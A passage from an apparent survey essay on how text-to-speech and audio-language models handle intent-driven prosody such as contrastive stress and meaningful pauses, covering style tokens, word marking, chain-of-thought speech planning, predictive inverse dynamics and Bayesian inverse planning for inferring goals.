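CAST counts successes, while Qian and colleagues report average pitch, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same voice. Suppose a voice raises the corrected word by 40 Hz in a quarter of its readings and makes no change for context in the rest. Its average rises by 10 Hz, which would look like contrastive focus on a graph. If its successes were independent of each other, it would get both sides right in only one pair in sixteen, or about 6%. That is slightly higher than the best CAST score for a voice when the corrected word wasn't identified for it.

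Results from two OpenAI models give some reason to doubt the measurements. GPT-4o showed the same pitch pattern as ProsodyLM in the Tom and Jerry scenes, but GPT-4o-mini-tts passed only four pairs on CAST. This may just mean that the larger model is better.

The most direct test would be to run ProsodyLM on CAST and have listeners as well as the detector judge the output. If it passed most of the pairs, much of the other systems' difficulty would come from how they represent speech. If it passed 5%, the two papers' findings would hardly conflict. Researchers could also calculate the average pitch of the two candidate words in the existing CAST recordings. A small rise on the right word would mean that the remark affects the voices too weakly or too rarely for them to pass, and no rise would mean that it has no effect.

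Qian and colleagues' listening tests can't settle this, because listeners heard excerpts in the style of popular novels, in which few of the sentences are likely to have been corrections. The listeners rated from one to five how well the intonation suited a dialogue. ProsodyLM scored 4.07, StyleTTS2 3.51 and one of the comparison models 2.82.

### Pauses that depend on meaning

Pauses separate the choice from its production more cleanly, because a comma reliably makes a voice pause. Pouw, Alishahi and Zuidema (2025), in *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems*, used this to study three publicly available systems, Tacotron2, SpeechT5 and Parler-TTS. Their test changes a few words and gives no outside context, so the sentence itself contains everything a voice needs to place the pause.

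Some of the sentences briefly mislead the reader. The pause belongs after "left" in "When Roger left the house was dark", but after "house" in "When Roger left the house it was dark". With a comma in the right place, all three systems lengthened the word before the comma and paused. Without commas, they never paused after "left" and occasionally paused after "house", where the pause usually goes in sentences that begin this way.

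In other sentences, where to pause depends on knowledge of the world. A boy can look at a painting with much enthusiasm or look at a painting with muted colours. The enthusiasm belongs to the boy, so a speaker may pause before "with", while the colours belong to the painting. The systems paused in neither case unless the sentence had a comma. Since they could produce the pause, the failure must lie in working out where it goes or in acting on that knowledge.

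The systems did better with simpler grammar. In "Most links are blue but they can be any color", they tended to mark the break before "but" even without a comma. However, a comma after "can", where a break is unnatural, produced a slightly stronger break than the one they made before "but" without a comma. Commas therefore work somewhat like the dashboard light in the driving example. They predict pauses so well in the training data that a system gains little by learning other cues.

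To see whether different data would help, Pouw and colleagues trained Parler-TTS further on two sets of about six hours of speech. One set contained natural recordings in which the speaker paused before a preposition, and all the commas were removed from its text. After training on this set, the model paused for longer overall, and the increase was larger where the meaning called for a pause. For instance, it paused more before "with genuine interest" than before "with muted colors".

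The other set seemed better designed for the purpose. It had 2,500 sentences like the one about enthusiasm and 2,500 like the one about colours. Tacotron2 read them aloud, with pauses only in the first kind. Pouw and colleagues again removed the commas, leaving meaning as the only clue. The model learned to pause longer before "with", but by the same amount in both kinds of sentence.

The model thus learned some of the distinction from natural recordings but did not learn it from the artificial pairs, even though only the pairs presented it as a contrast. This suggests that generated examples may not fix CAST's problem, including the roughly 10,000 that Turetzky and colleagues released for that purpose. Pouw and colleagues think the difference between natural and synthetic speech needs more study. However, they tried only one model and a few hours of speech, and a stronger model might need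 fewer clues. They also measured only durations, so they would have missed a break that a system marked with pitch alone.

People don't always mark these distinctions either. Pouw and colleagues cite an experiment by Jesse Snedeker and John Trueswell that does keep the sentence constant and change the context. Speakers had to say "Tap the frog with the flower" in a room with a flower, a frog and a frog wearing a flower. Speakers who knew the instruction was ambiguous paused after "frog" when the listener was meant to tap with the flower. As in Breen and colleagues' experiments on corrections, the distinction depended on speakers noticing the ambiguity.

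### Asking a model what an accent means

The same design works for listening if the sentence stays constant and the stress moves. Yosha and colleagues had an actor record sentences such as "I didn't take your book" with the stress on different words. Stressing "your" suggests that the speaker took somebody else's book, and stressing "book" suggests that they took something else of yours. The listener chooses between two written interpretations. The recordings come without a conversation, so the listener has to infer from the stress which question the sentence answers, as in Roberts's account of accommodation.

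| Who chose the meaning | What they received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | recording | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | transcript with the stressed words marked | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | transcript and the detector's guess at the stressed words | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio | recording | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | recording | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | recording | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio after training on accents | recording | 86.2% |

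Several other audio models did little better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. GPT-4o could usually interpret stress when its position was marked in writing, but its audio version lost much of that ability when it had to listen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models, marked far too many words when Yosha and colleagues asked it which were stressed. It found 75% of the stressed words, but only 36% of the words it marked were stressed.

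Training can fix much of the problem, as the last row shows. Yosha and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on synthetic recordings of the same sentences with different accents, paired with the meaning each accent gives. Its score on the actor's recordings rose from 53.2% to 86.2%, and it scored 87.6% on a second set with four other speakers. When they left the part of the model that processes sound unchanged during training, it still reached 78.4%. The original model therefore already contained most of the necessary information about the accents. It had learned to transcribe speech and answer questions about it, but not to use accents to infer meaning.

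This training succeeded with synthetic pairs, unlike the attempt by Pouw and colleagues. But it gave the model the intended meaning of each recording as a target, and ordinary recordings have no such labels. The result therefore shows that a model can learn the connection when explicitly taught it, but not that it would learn it through imitation.

These scores come from an earlier generation of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni both date from 2025, and most of CAST's voices are about as old. Developers have also begun to work on the problem directly. The *ISCSLP 2026 CoT-TTS Challenge* (2026), for example, gives systems the preceding turns of film and television dialogue and requires them to reason about how the next line should sound before speaking it.

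### Information that never reaches the answer

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a clear case of a model failing to use audio. They prompted Qwen2-Audio to label how prominent each word of an audiobook was. It labelled 43.1% of the words correctly from the text alone and 39.2% when it was also given the recording. Yet the best speech model in their study labelled about twice as many words correctly as Qwen2-Audio. That model used the internal states of Whisper, whose design Qwen2-Audio's audio component follows.

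To measure how much prosodic information models use in their answers, Peng and Nuchged gave each of four models a transcript, then a recording, then a transcript with the prosody described in words. The improvement from the plain transcript to the one with descriptions shows how much a model benefits when the prosody is spelled out, and they calculated how much of that improvement the recording produced.

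In telling questions from statements, three of the models gained only 30% to 36% of the possible improvement from the recording, and the fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, gained none. It answered "statement" for every recording, although a simple classifier could separate the questions from the statements perfectly using the model's internal states. In seven of the eleven combinations of model and prosody type that Peng and Nuchged tested, the information was present but underused.

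They then changed the models' internal states. They calculated the average difference between a model's states for two kinds of speech, such as angry and neutral, and added it to the model's state just before it answered. In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni originally recognised 37% of the angry recordings, and with a large enough change to its state it labelled all of them angry. So the state influences the model's answer, as well as being readable by an outside classifier. But a large change also made the models mislabel some of the other recordings, so it biased their answers without making them better at telling the recordings apart.

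Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced speaking style through a partly different set of models. Actors had read the same sentences in seven ways, including happily, sadly, laughing and in a whisper. A classifier could identify the style from the models' audio components with 82% to 85% accuracy, even for Whisper, whose only task is to transcribe the words. The three models that can answer questions were right 20%, 23% and 54% of the time when asked to describe the tone. One of them, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles.

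The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The classifier had learned the seven labels from examples, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words. The question suggested answers such as "neutral" and "whispering", but it didn't mention over-careful pronunciation, one of the seven styles. Koduru and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Omni called some of the sad recordings "sleepy", which suggests that it detected the slow, quiet delivery but described it with a different word.

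They attribute the differences between models mainly to training. Qwen2.5-Omni, which learned to produce speech as well as text, recognised 94% of the whispers, while Qwen2-Audio, which learned to produce only text, recognised 1%. On this account, a model keeps track of how people sound if it has to produce speech itself. That would favour imitation, but the two models also differ in their language models and in how these connect to the audio, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Qwen2.5-Omni is also one of the models in which Peng and Nuchged found underused information. When it had to tell a question from a statement, hearing the speaker helped it only 36% as much as a written description did.

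## Giving the imitator a variable that stands for intent

Recordings don't include the speaker's intent, so an ordinary imitator learns only the probability of each accent, p(a|c), summed over every intent *z*. Developers can instead give the imitator a variable that stands for *z*.

The system then learns the two factors in that sum separately. One part chooses a value of *z* from the context, following p(z|c), and another produces speech from that value and the context, following p(a|z,c). If this works, a developer can see which intent the system has chosen and change it.

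The difficulty is finding values for *z*. During training, something has to supply a value for each recording. In use there is no recording, so something else has to supply it. Developers have tried several sources:

| Variable | Source in training | Source in use |
|---|---|---|
| Style code | the recording being imitated | another recording, or a setting that a person picks |
| Mark on a word | the makers of the dataset, or a program that measures the recording | a person, or a language model that reads the text |
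| Written plan | a language model that explains the line afterwards | the system itself, before it speaks |
| Inner speech | a model that watches the demonstration | the system itself, or a person |
| Future state | what happens next in the recording | a predictor |

A variable that stands for intent may encode a reason, such as "correct the listener about who booked the flight", or only a manner, such as "raise the pitch on the second word". Both put the accent on "manager" in "The manager booked the flight". But in "The flight was booked by the manager", the reason still puts the accent on "manager", while the manner puts it on "flight", which wrongly suggests that the listener was mistaken about what was booked.

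### Style codes

In 2017 and 2018, Google researchers added variables of this kind to Tacotron, a text-to-speech system that predicts audio directly from letters or phonemes. Until then, Tacotron had stored what it learned about prosody in its weights, where nobody could adjust it.

Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering Latent Style Factors for Expressive Speech Synthesis*, gave Tacotron ten "style tokens", which are lists of numbers that started out random and were shared by every training sentence. At each moment the system mixed the tokens in whatever proportions helped it reproduce the recording, and training adjusted the numbers to reduce the remaining error. The recordings had no style labels and came from one person who mostly spoke neutrally but occasionally played a game-show host or read out jokes and poems.

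Wang and colleagues then steered the voice towards one token at a time. One token made it sound sloppy, another robotic and another high-pitched. Each had much the same effect on different sentences, which they count as an advantage because it makes the control predictable. It also means that the tokens encode manners of speaking. A setting that raises the pitch of the whole sentence, whatever the words are, contains no information about which word the listener got wrong.

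Skerry-Ryan and colleagues instead computed a code from a recording, using a *reference encoder* that compresses the recording into 128 numbers. Tacotron then produces speech from those numbers, the text and the speaker's identity. In training, the encoder's input is the same recording that the system has to reproduce. A large enough code could store the whole recording, so they kept the code small. The text already supplies the speech sounds and another input identifies the speaker, so the 128 numbers are best used to store what those inputs leave out.

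Defining prosody by subtraction also removes the effects of the recording conditions, but the system has no separate input for those, so the code has to capture them too, as Skerry-Ryan and colleagues acknowledge. Once the words and the speaker are accounted for, an accent on "manager", a tired voice and an echoing room are all left over, and nothing in the procedure picks out the part that the speaker meant.

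In use, a person supplies a recording and the system imitates its prosody, a task the researchers call "say it like this." It does this fairly well. The researchers trained one version on 147 hours of audiobooks by a single reader and checked its pitch in short stretches of sound. They counted a stretch as an error if its pitch was more than 20% away from the reference, or if only one of the two had pitch. With the code, the error rate fell from 53.2% to 28.1%, and from 59.6% to 38.0% when the reference came from a speaker the system had never been trained on. Listeners also judged the prosody closer to the reference with the code, by about 1.5 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

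All of these tests measure resemblance to the reference. If someone records "The MANAGER booked the flight" and has the voice copy it, the copy will make the right correction, but only because a person has already worked out where the accent goes. The same code can also shape a different sentence, and if it stores a pitch peak near the beginning, the new sentence may get an early peak regardless of which word is there.

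The code can also make the system less likely to learn the reason for an accent. Suppose the developers add the colleague's remark to Tacotron's input. If the code already reveals the accent, the remark does not reduce the training loss, although without the code it could have reduced it by up to one bit. The code then acts like the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues suggest that later systems could predict the code from the state of the conversation. That would restore the context, but the predictor would also be an imitator, with the same weak incentive to learn to recognise when speakers are correcting each other. A style code does let a voice avoid average prosody by committing to one reading, though not necessarily the right one.

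### Marking the word

A developer who knows which word needs an accent can mark it in the text. In *Controlling Prosody in End-to-End TTS*, Latif, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a dataset for contrastive focus, which they describe as emphasis on a word that goes against what the listener presupposes. They trained a voice on text with control tokens marking the emphasis. They compared its speech with natural recordings and found that it had accurately learned how pitch, loudness and length change on a contrasted word. They suggest that the software in a smart speaker could add these tokens itself.

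A mark of this kind is closer to a reason than a style token is, because it stays with the word. If "manager" has the mark, "manager" gets the accent in either version of the sentence. But the mark only records a conclusion, and a person or program must first have worked out that the colleague was wrong about who did the booking.

*BERT, can HE predict contrastive focus?* (2022) describes an attempt to automate that step. A program measured how prominent each word was in audiobook recordings and gave it one of three labels, using the method that produced Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's labels. FastSpeech 2, a text-to-speech system, learned to generate speech from the text and these labels. The language model BERT learned to predict the labels from the text alone, so that it could supply them when there was no recording.

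The researchers tested BERT on personal pronouns, as in "HE loves her". Pronouns are rarely prominent, and when they are, the speaker is usually contrasting one person with another, so a predictor can't do well by just following the usual pattern. In three people's readings of the same novel, the researchers found 493 pronouns that at least one reader had stressed for contrast. All three had stressed 310 of them, so for most of these pronouns the contrast must have been clear from the text.

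| How the label was predicted | Contrastive pronouns found |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 7.9% |
| BERT's design, with no earlier training on text | 17.8% |
| BERT | 23.9% |

These figures cover the 393 pronouns that at least two readers stressed. BERT found 55.2% of strongly prominent words in general. The version without pretraining did well mainly where a word's position predicted its prominence, such as just before a punctuation mark, and pretraining added only six points. Adding one previous sentence as context made no difference, and with two the score was 21.6%.

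Language models have improved much since BERT, and the larger ones that Turetzky and colleagues tested usually identified the right word when a remark called for it. A developer could therefore replace BERT with a better predictor. But the voice would still have to follow the mark, which the voices in the same benchmark seldom did reliably.

In *BERT, can HE predict contrastive focus?*, FastSpeech 2 had some of the same trouble. Thirty listeners heard 30 sentences, each in three versions that differed only in the pronoun's label, and ranked the versions by how prominent the pronoun was. The median ranking followed the labels, but in some sentences listeners couldn't hear a difference. The labels may be part of the cause, because the measuring program sometimes marked a word as strongly prominent when the pitch had only risen at the end of a phrase. Latif and colleagues defined their mark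 by the contrast it expresses, whereas a label that a program measures from sound describes how a word was spoken, and the same label can cover several causes.

Some accents also depended on the reader. One of the three readers stressed "I" so often that some characters came across as passive-aggressive, as in "I am going to Gretna Green", implying that the listener was not. Leaving out that accent would also have been correct, but it would have changed the character. No predictor given only the text of the novel could predict which interpretation this reader had chosen. The paper suggests using another source of information where one exists, such as the original speaker's voice when a system translates speech into another language.

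### Writing a plan before speaking

A plan in ordinary language can include the reason as well as the result. *COT-TTS* (Bian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to write such a plan before it speaks. "CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final output. The system receives a recording of the conversation so far, the line to say and a sample of the voice to use. It first transcribes the conversation with notes on each speaker's emotion, then writes the plan, then produces the speech.

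In one of their illustrations, someone complains about a broken promise to come, and the other person apologises. The next line is "I really tried to come early." The plan has five kinds of reasoning:

- *language act*: the line is an explanation
- *scene*: somebody has broken a promise
- *thinking and motivation*: the speaker wants to show sincerity
- *expected outcome*: the speaker wants to ease the other person's anger
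- *course of the emotion*: the speaker is earnest and apologetic

The plan then gives the line a length of 3.5 seconds and an emotional intensity of 0.75, and ends with a one-sentence summary. Several of these entries are reasons. The expected outcome is what Grice would call a further goal, because the listener could still be angry after fully understanding that the speaker had tried to come early.

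The training data came from about 100,000 hours of Chinese and English films, television series and radio dramas. Bian and colleagues turned these into nine million examples, with a filtered set of one million for the last stage of training. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and compared them with seven chains of existing models totalling 34 to 39 billion parameters. In most of the chains, a language model analysed the conversation and wrote instructions for a separate controllable voice. Listeners scored the results from one to five:

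| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Best chain of larger models | 3.50 | 3.95 |
| COT-TTS, 0.6 billion parameters | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| COT-TTS, 1.7 billion parameters | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The listeners heard the conversation, saw the plan and then heard the line. Their single score covered whether the delivery suited the conversation, whether it matched the plan and how good it sounded. A sensible plan could therefore have persuaded some of them that an odd delivery was deliberate.

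### Whether the reasoning improves the speech

To test whether the reasoning causes the higher scores, one would train the same model on the same conversations without the reasoning. Bian and colleagues removed or changed parts of the training in several comparisons, but they did not remove the reasoning in any of them.

Another possible cause is that listeners were responding largely to timing and sound quality, as one of these comparisons suggests. In the last stage of training, the full version used only good recordings, while a variant instead received automatic quality ratings as an extra input. The variant had the same training in writing plans, but listeners gave it 3.60 in English, about level with the best chain, and 3.55 in Chinese, below the best chain. Its lines also differed in length from the original actor's by about five seconds on average, as did those of most of the chains,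 compared with about one second for the full version.

Better-reasoned plans didn't come with better speech either. A language model graded the plans on their understanding of the conversation, logic and useful information. In English, the best chain's plans scored 3.60 out of 5 overall and the 0.6-billion model's scored 2.30, yet listeners preferred the small model's speech. When another language model revised the small model's plans, their grades rose to 2.83 in English and from 2.47 to 3.46 in Chinese, but listeners' scores for the speech fell from 4.15 to 3.50 in English and from 4.20 to 3.35 in Chinese.

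Bian and colleagues attribute the drop to large revisions, which produce plans unlike those in the training data and so lead to repetition, stray sounds or hurried speech. That is plausible, but a person given a clearer account of why a character is speaking would not start repeating words. This suggests that the model has learned to associate speech with plans of a familiar form, more than with the reasons the plans describe.

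Some parts of the plan clearly affect the speech. When the researchers changed the planned length of one line from 5.54 seconds to values between 4.5 and 8.5, or raised or lowered its planned intensity, the speech changed accordingly. But length and intensity only describe how the line is spoken. It would be more revealing to change the expected outcome from "ease A's anger" to "make A feel guilty", keep the length and intensity the same, and ask listeners who hadn't seen the plan what the speaker wanted. The earlier conversation must also affect the delivery directly, because in an angry scene it was hard to make the speech sound happy even by changing the emotion in the plan.

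A language model wrote the explanations in the training data, not the people who spoke the lines. The *ISCSLP 2026 CoT-TTS Challenge*, which several of the same researchers organised, prints the instructions for producing them. The language model received the line, the surrounding dialogue and an emotion tag, and wrote the five kinds of analysis. The tag began as the output of a program that recognises emotion from the recorded speech, so the language model already had information about how the actor sounded when it explained why the character would sound that way.

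Such an explanation may well be right, because scriptwriters usually give characters reasons for what they feel, but nobody checked it with the writer or the actor. People rated the explanations in the challenge's test set for accuracy and for consistency with the recorded line. They could judge whether an explanation suited the conversation and the delivery, but not whether it was the actual reason for the delivery.

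A written plan is therefore similar to the 128-number code in that both contain information taken from the recording during training, and in use the system has to guess that information from the context. People can read the plan and disagree with it, which they can't do with the code, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determine the sound.

The booking sentence would be a hard case for COT-TTS. Bian and colleagues removed examples with weak emotional expression from the final training set, which probably excluded many calm corrections about who did what. The plan also has no entry for which word to stress. In English, the smaller model's pitch had a correlation of 0.17 with the original actor's, within the chains' range of 0.12 to 0.23. A low correlation isn't a failure in itself, since actors can say a line well in many ways, but this result is no evidence that the reasoning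 improved the melody.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Speech*, describe a system from Xiaomi that plans both intent and stress. They call the approach *Borderless Long Speech Synthesis* because it is meant for whole scenes and stories. Their example is Poe's *The Tell-Tale Heart*, whose narrator begins calmly and ends up screaming, so how tense a sentence should sound depends on how far the narrator has already lost control. The system first plans the overall emotional development, then the tone, pace and intent of each sentence, then details such as where the stress falls. For the booking sentence, it could note that the speaker is correcting somebody and mark "manager" for stress.

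During training, the researchers left random entries of the plan blank so that the system wouldn't depend too heavily on any one entry. They report that both this technique and the planning stage markedly improved how well the system followed complex instructions. They give no figures, because they consider existing measures inadequate for long, expressive recordings, and instead point readers to audio samples. Listeners can judge from the samples whether the system speaks expressively, but not whether the planned intent contributed to that.

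### Inner speech for robots and games

In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) try the same idea on actions. They start from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that people use silent speech to regulate what they do. For their system, MIMIC, they write the demonstrator's behaviour as a sum over possible inner speech, which takes the place of *z*, and try to learn the two factors separately.

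Nobody recorded what the demonstrators were thinking, so the researchers gave GPT-4o eight short animations of demonstrations at a time. They told it to take the role of the person or robot and describe its inner thoughts, using only phrases that distinguished one demonstration from another. They converted each description into a list of numbers. One network learned to choose actions based on the current situation and this list, and another learned to produce the list from recent images. When MIMIC runs, it generates new inner speech at regular intervals, or a person can supply the first description.

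MIMIC did better than behavioural cloning with the same kind of action network. On a task where a robot must turn and move a box to line it up with a target, the success rate rose from 66% to 80%. In *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook together, the average joint reward with a simulated human partner rose from 115.8 to 151.8 in one kitchen and from 215.8 to 227.6 in another. The 80% result is somewhat favourable to MIMIC, because the researchers tried several schedules for producing inner speech and reported the one with the highest success rate. With the schedule that gave the most varied behaviour, MIMIC succeeded 72% of the time, still above the 66% for behavioural cloning.

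The content of the inner speech explained only part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced it with random numbers, the robot still did better than with plain cloning, though not as well as with the descriptions. They also tried a code that identified which of eight groups of similar demonstrations the behaviour belonged to, and this worked less well than the random numbers. An extra input can therefore help even if it means nothing, so any claim that intent causes an improvement needs a comparison like this one.

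The descriptions are mostly about technique. In one, the robot grips the box from the right and rotates it anticlockwise, and in another, it approaches diagonally and turns the box quickly. This follows from the instructions, because every demonstrator was trying to line up the box. The goal couldn't distinguish the demonstrations, so GPT-4o had to describe how their techniques differed.

Such descriptions are still useful for control. When the researchers started MIMIC with descriptions of demonstrations it hadn't trained on, its average ratings for how well the behaviour matched ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. However, GPT-4o both wrote the descriptions and gave the ratings. *Thought cloning*, an earlier method, instead trains on a record of what the demonstrator was thinking at each step. Such a record would be better evidence of intent, but hardly any recordings include one.

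### Predicting where the demonstrator is heading

A recording of actions shows where they led, so *predictive inverse dynamics models* can use it without anyone having to describe the demonstrator's thoughts. One part of the system predicts a future state, such as where a player will be shortly. The other, the *inverse dynamics model*, chooses an action that leads there from the current state. The recording supplies the real future state during training, but the system has to rely on its prediction when in use.

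Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, work out how much this can help. Suppose that players reach a junction and half of them push the joystick left, which counts as −1, while half push it right, which counts as +1. A cloned policy that minimises squared error will predict 0 and go straight into the wall, with an average squared error of 1. If the system knows where each player went next, it can predict the action exactly. In general, the reduction in squared error is

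Δ = E[Var(E[a | s, s′] | s)]

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the future state and *a* is the action. The formula measures how much the best prediction of the action changes as the future changes. It is 1 at the junction. It is never negative, and it is zero if knowing the future doesn't alter the predicted action.

That calculation uses the real future, which the system doesn't have when it acts. A prediction made from the current state can't add information about which way this player would have gone. It can still help the system commit to one direction instead of averaging the two, and it can make the action easier to learn from a few examples. Schäfer and colleagues show that the method needs no more demonstrations than cloning if the squared bias from using predicted futures is no larger than Δ, given enough data and models that are otherwise equally biased. The conference version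 of *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?* adds that the predictions also introduce variance.

In four simple navigation tasks, cloning needed on average three times as many human demonstrations as the new method, and up to five times as many, to perform equally well. The researchers also tested both methods on a 36-second course in the video game *Bleeding Edge*, where the system's only input was the images on the screen. There, cloning needed 66% more demonstrations than the new method to reach 80% success. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* reports that with fifteen demonstrations the new method succeeded 85% of the time, while cloning levelled off at around 60%.

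The details of the navigation experiments make it hard to accept Microsoft's claim that this result is evidence that imitation becomes easier once a system has the intent behind an action. The predicted state was only one step ahead, so the supposed intent was where the player would be a moment later. The input already included the position of every goal and whether the player had reached it, so the system had no hidden goal to discover. The predictor worked directly from stored examples and had no training objective of its own.

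*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a simpler explanation: the inverse dynamics model has an easier and less random function to learn. Players differ in where they go, but they all move the joystick in much the same way to get from one place to another. A system can learn these movements from fewer examples, without learning why players wanted to go where they did.

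A state further in the future could reveal more about a goal. If a player crosses three rooms and stops at a door, the door is a better guide to what they wanted than their first step was. For speech, the nearest equivalent would be the listener's reply. A system could predict that the colleague will say "Oh, I thought it was the assistant", then choose the accent most likely to get that answer. Recorded conversations would supply real replies for training, so a language model wouldn't need to infer the speaker's motives. Audiobooks would be much less useful because their readers get no reply.

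## Inferring goals by inverting a model of planning

Inverse planning assumes that people usually do things that serve their goals. An observer lists the goals a person might have, predicts what someone with each goal would do, and compares the predictions with what the person did. The methods above instead take their stand-in for intent from the recording, from a language model's explanation or from what happened next.

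Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this as Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the probability of each goal before the person acts. The factor before it comes from a model of planning, which gives every available action a value, Q, for each goal. In a maze, Q could be minus the distance the person would have to travel to reach the goal if they started with that action. People don't always choose the best action, so the model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ). The person acts at random if β is zero and chooses the best action more reliably as β increases.

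Suppose a stranger is walking either to the library or to the station, and both are equally likely. At each junction, turning left makes the walk to the library one minute shorter than turning right would, and the walk to the station one minute longer. If Q counts minutes and β is 2, somebody going to the library turns left with probability

e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

and somebody going to the station does so with probability 0.12. A left turn is therefore about 7.4 times as likely from a library-goer, and seeing one raises the probability of the library from 0.50 to 0.88. A second left turn multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98. A right turn would have brought the odds back to even.

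The result depends on how reliable the observer thinks walkers are:

| β | Library, after one left turn | Library, after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The inference also depends on the starting probabilities. If only one walker in ten goes to the library, two left turns at β = 2 raise the probability that a walker is going there to 0.86.

A behavioural clone of the town's walkers would learn what share of them turn left, across all destinations, and would need recordings from these junctions to do so. The inverse planner needs a map and a list of destinations, and can then interpret a turn even at a junction where nobody has been recorded.

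A listener can treat an accent as an action in the same way. If the four questions that "The manager booked the flight" might answer are equally likely, and speakers always follow the rules for placing the accent, then an accent on "flight" rules out one question and leaves the other three with a probability of one third each.

### Agreement with people's judgements

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 viewers 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

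A wall stood in the dot's way, sometimes with a gap in it. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for the goal behind the gap than when it took the same path round a solid wall. Because the path was the same, the difference in their judgements came entirely from the shortcut the dot could have taken.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same dot and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of three versions of inverse planning and of a simple heuristic, that the dot is heading for whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlations.

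| Assumption | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The latest move shows the goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did nearly as well as the best model in the first two experiments because most paths clearly led toward one goal. It went wrong when the latest moves were ambiguous. Viewers remembered that a dot had ignored the gap and sometimes rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another, while the heuristic rated them about equal. In the third experiment, only the model that allowed for a stop on the way came close to people's predictions.

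Inverse planning can therefore match human judgements very closely if the researchers choose the right kind of goal for each task. They also fitted β to the ratings, with best values of 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The correlations measure agreement with people, so a mistake shared by people and the model would count as a success.

The third experiment also shows how an observer can avoid reading too much into a path. Any path fits some list of stops, since every square the dot crossed could have been a goal. A Bayesian observer can limit this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so that a small detour is more likely to be noise than a deliberate stop. If the dot makes a large detour through the same square from several starting points, a deliberate stop becomes the better explanation. The viewers' confidence in that explanation rose at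 about the rate the model predicted.

Once an observer has inferred a person's goal, the same planning model can predict what that person will do elsewhere. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used an earlier version of the model to predict how an agent would act in new situations or when obstacles changed.

### Demonstrators who plan badly

The exp(βQ) rule treats mistakes as separate slips, as if people always knew the best action and sometimes failed to take it. Many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a maze in which three coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works once. One player heads for the blue gem, realises that it needs another key and turns back. Another uses its first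 key to get closer to the blue gem without collecting two other keys it needs, and can never reach the gem. An observer can still tell that this player wanted the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a player that examines only a limited number of future positions before it moves. It picks a promising one of these, goes there, and plans again. The observer's program keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that fit the player's moves, and extends a plan only when the player has moved past the end of it. The program therefore doesn't have to solve the whole maze in advance for every possible goal.

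In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal at intervals in ten games, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The program's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method based on exp(βQ). When the first player turned back, people and the new program both switched to the blue gem, but the standard method kept favouring the yellow one because it treats turning back as a plausible way of undoing a random slip.

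The program was also much more accurate than the standard method on large puzzles. After three quarters of a maze game, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, while the standard method did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing. In a simulated computer break-in with 20 possible aims, the program scored 87% and the standard method 5%. Much of this gap arose because the standard method had not finished computing its solutions to such large puzzles. When the researchers gave the standard method the players' moves in advance, so that it knew which positions to study, it scored 80% on the maze game and 100% on the break-in.

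Games played by five people were a better test of the planning model, because nobody knew how those players planned. The program identified their goals 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. But it always chose from a short list that included the right goal.

### Estimating a reward instead of choosing a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function instead of relying on a list of possible goals. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that watches an expert driver and must then cross a city quickly. A system that copies the driver's actions might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. An IRL system might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then look for such roads anywhere.

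To do this, the designer describes each road by a set of features, φ, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them, R = w·φ. The system guesses the weights *w*, finds the best behaviour for those weights, compares it with the expert's and adjusts the guess. A fixed goal is the special case in which the reward is one at the destination and zero elsewhere.

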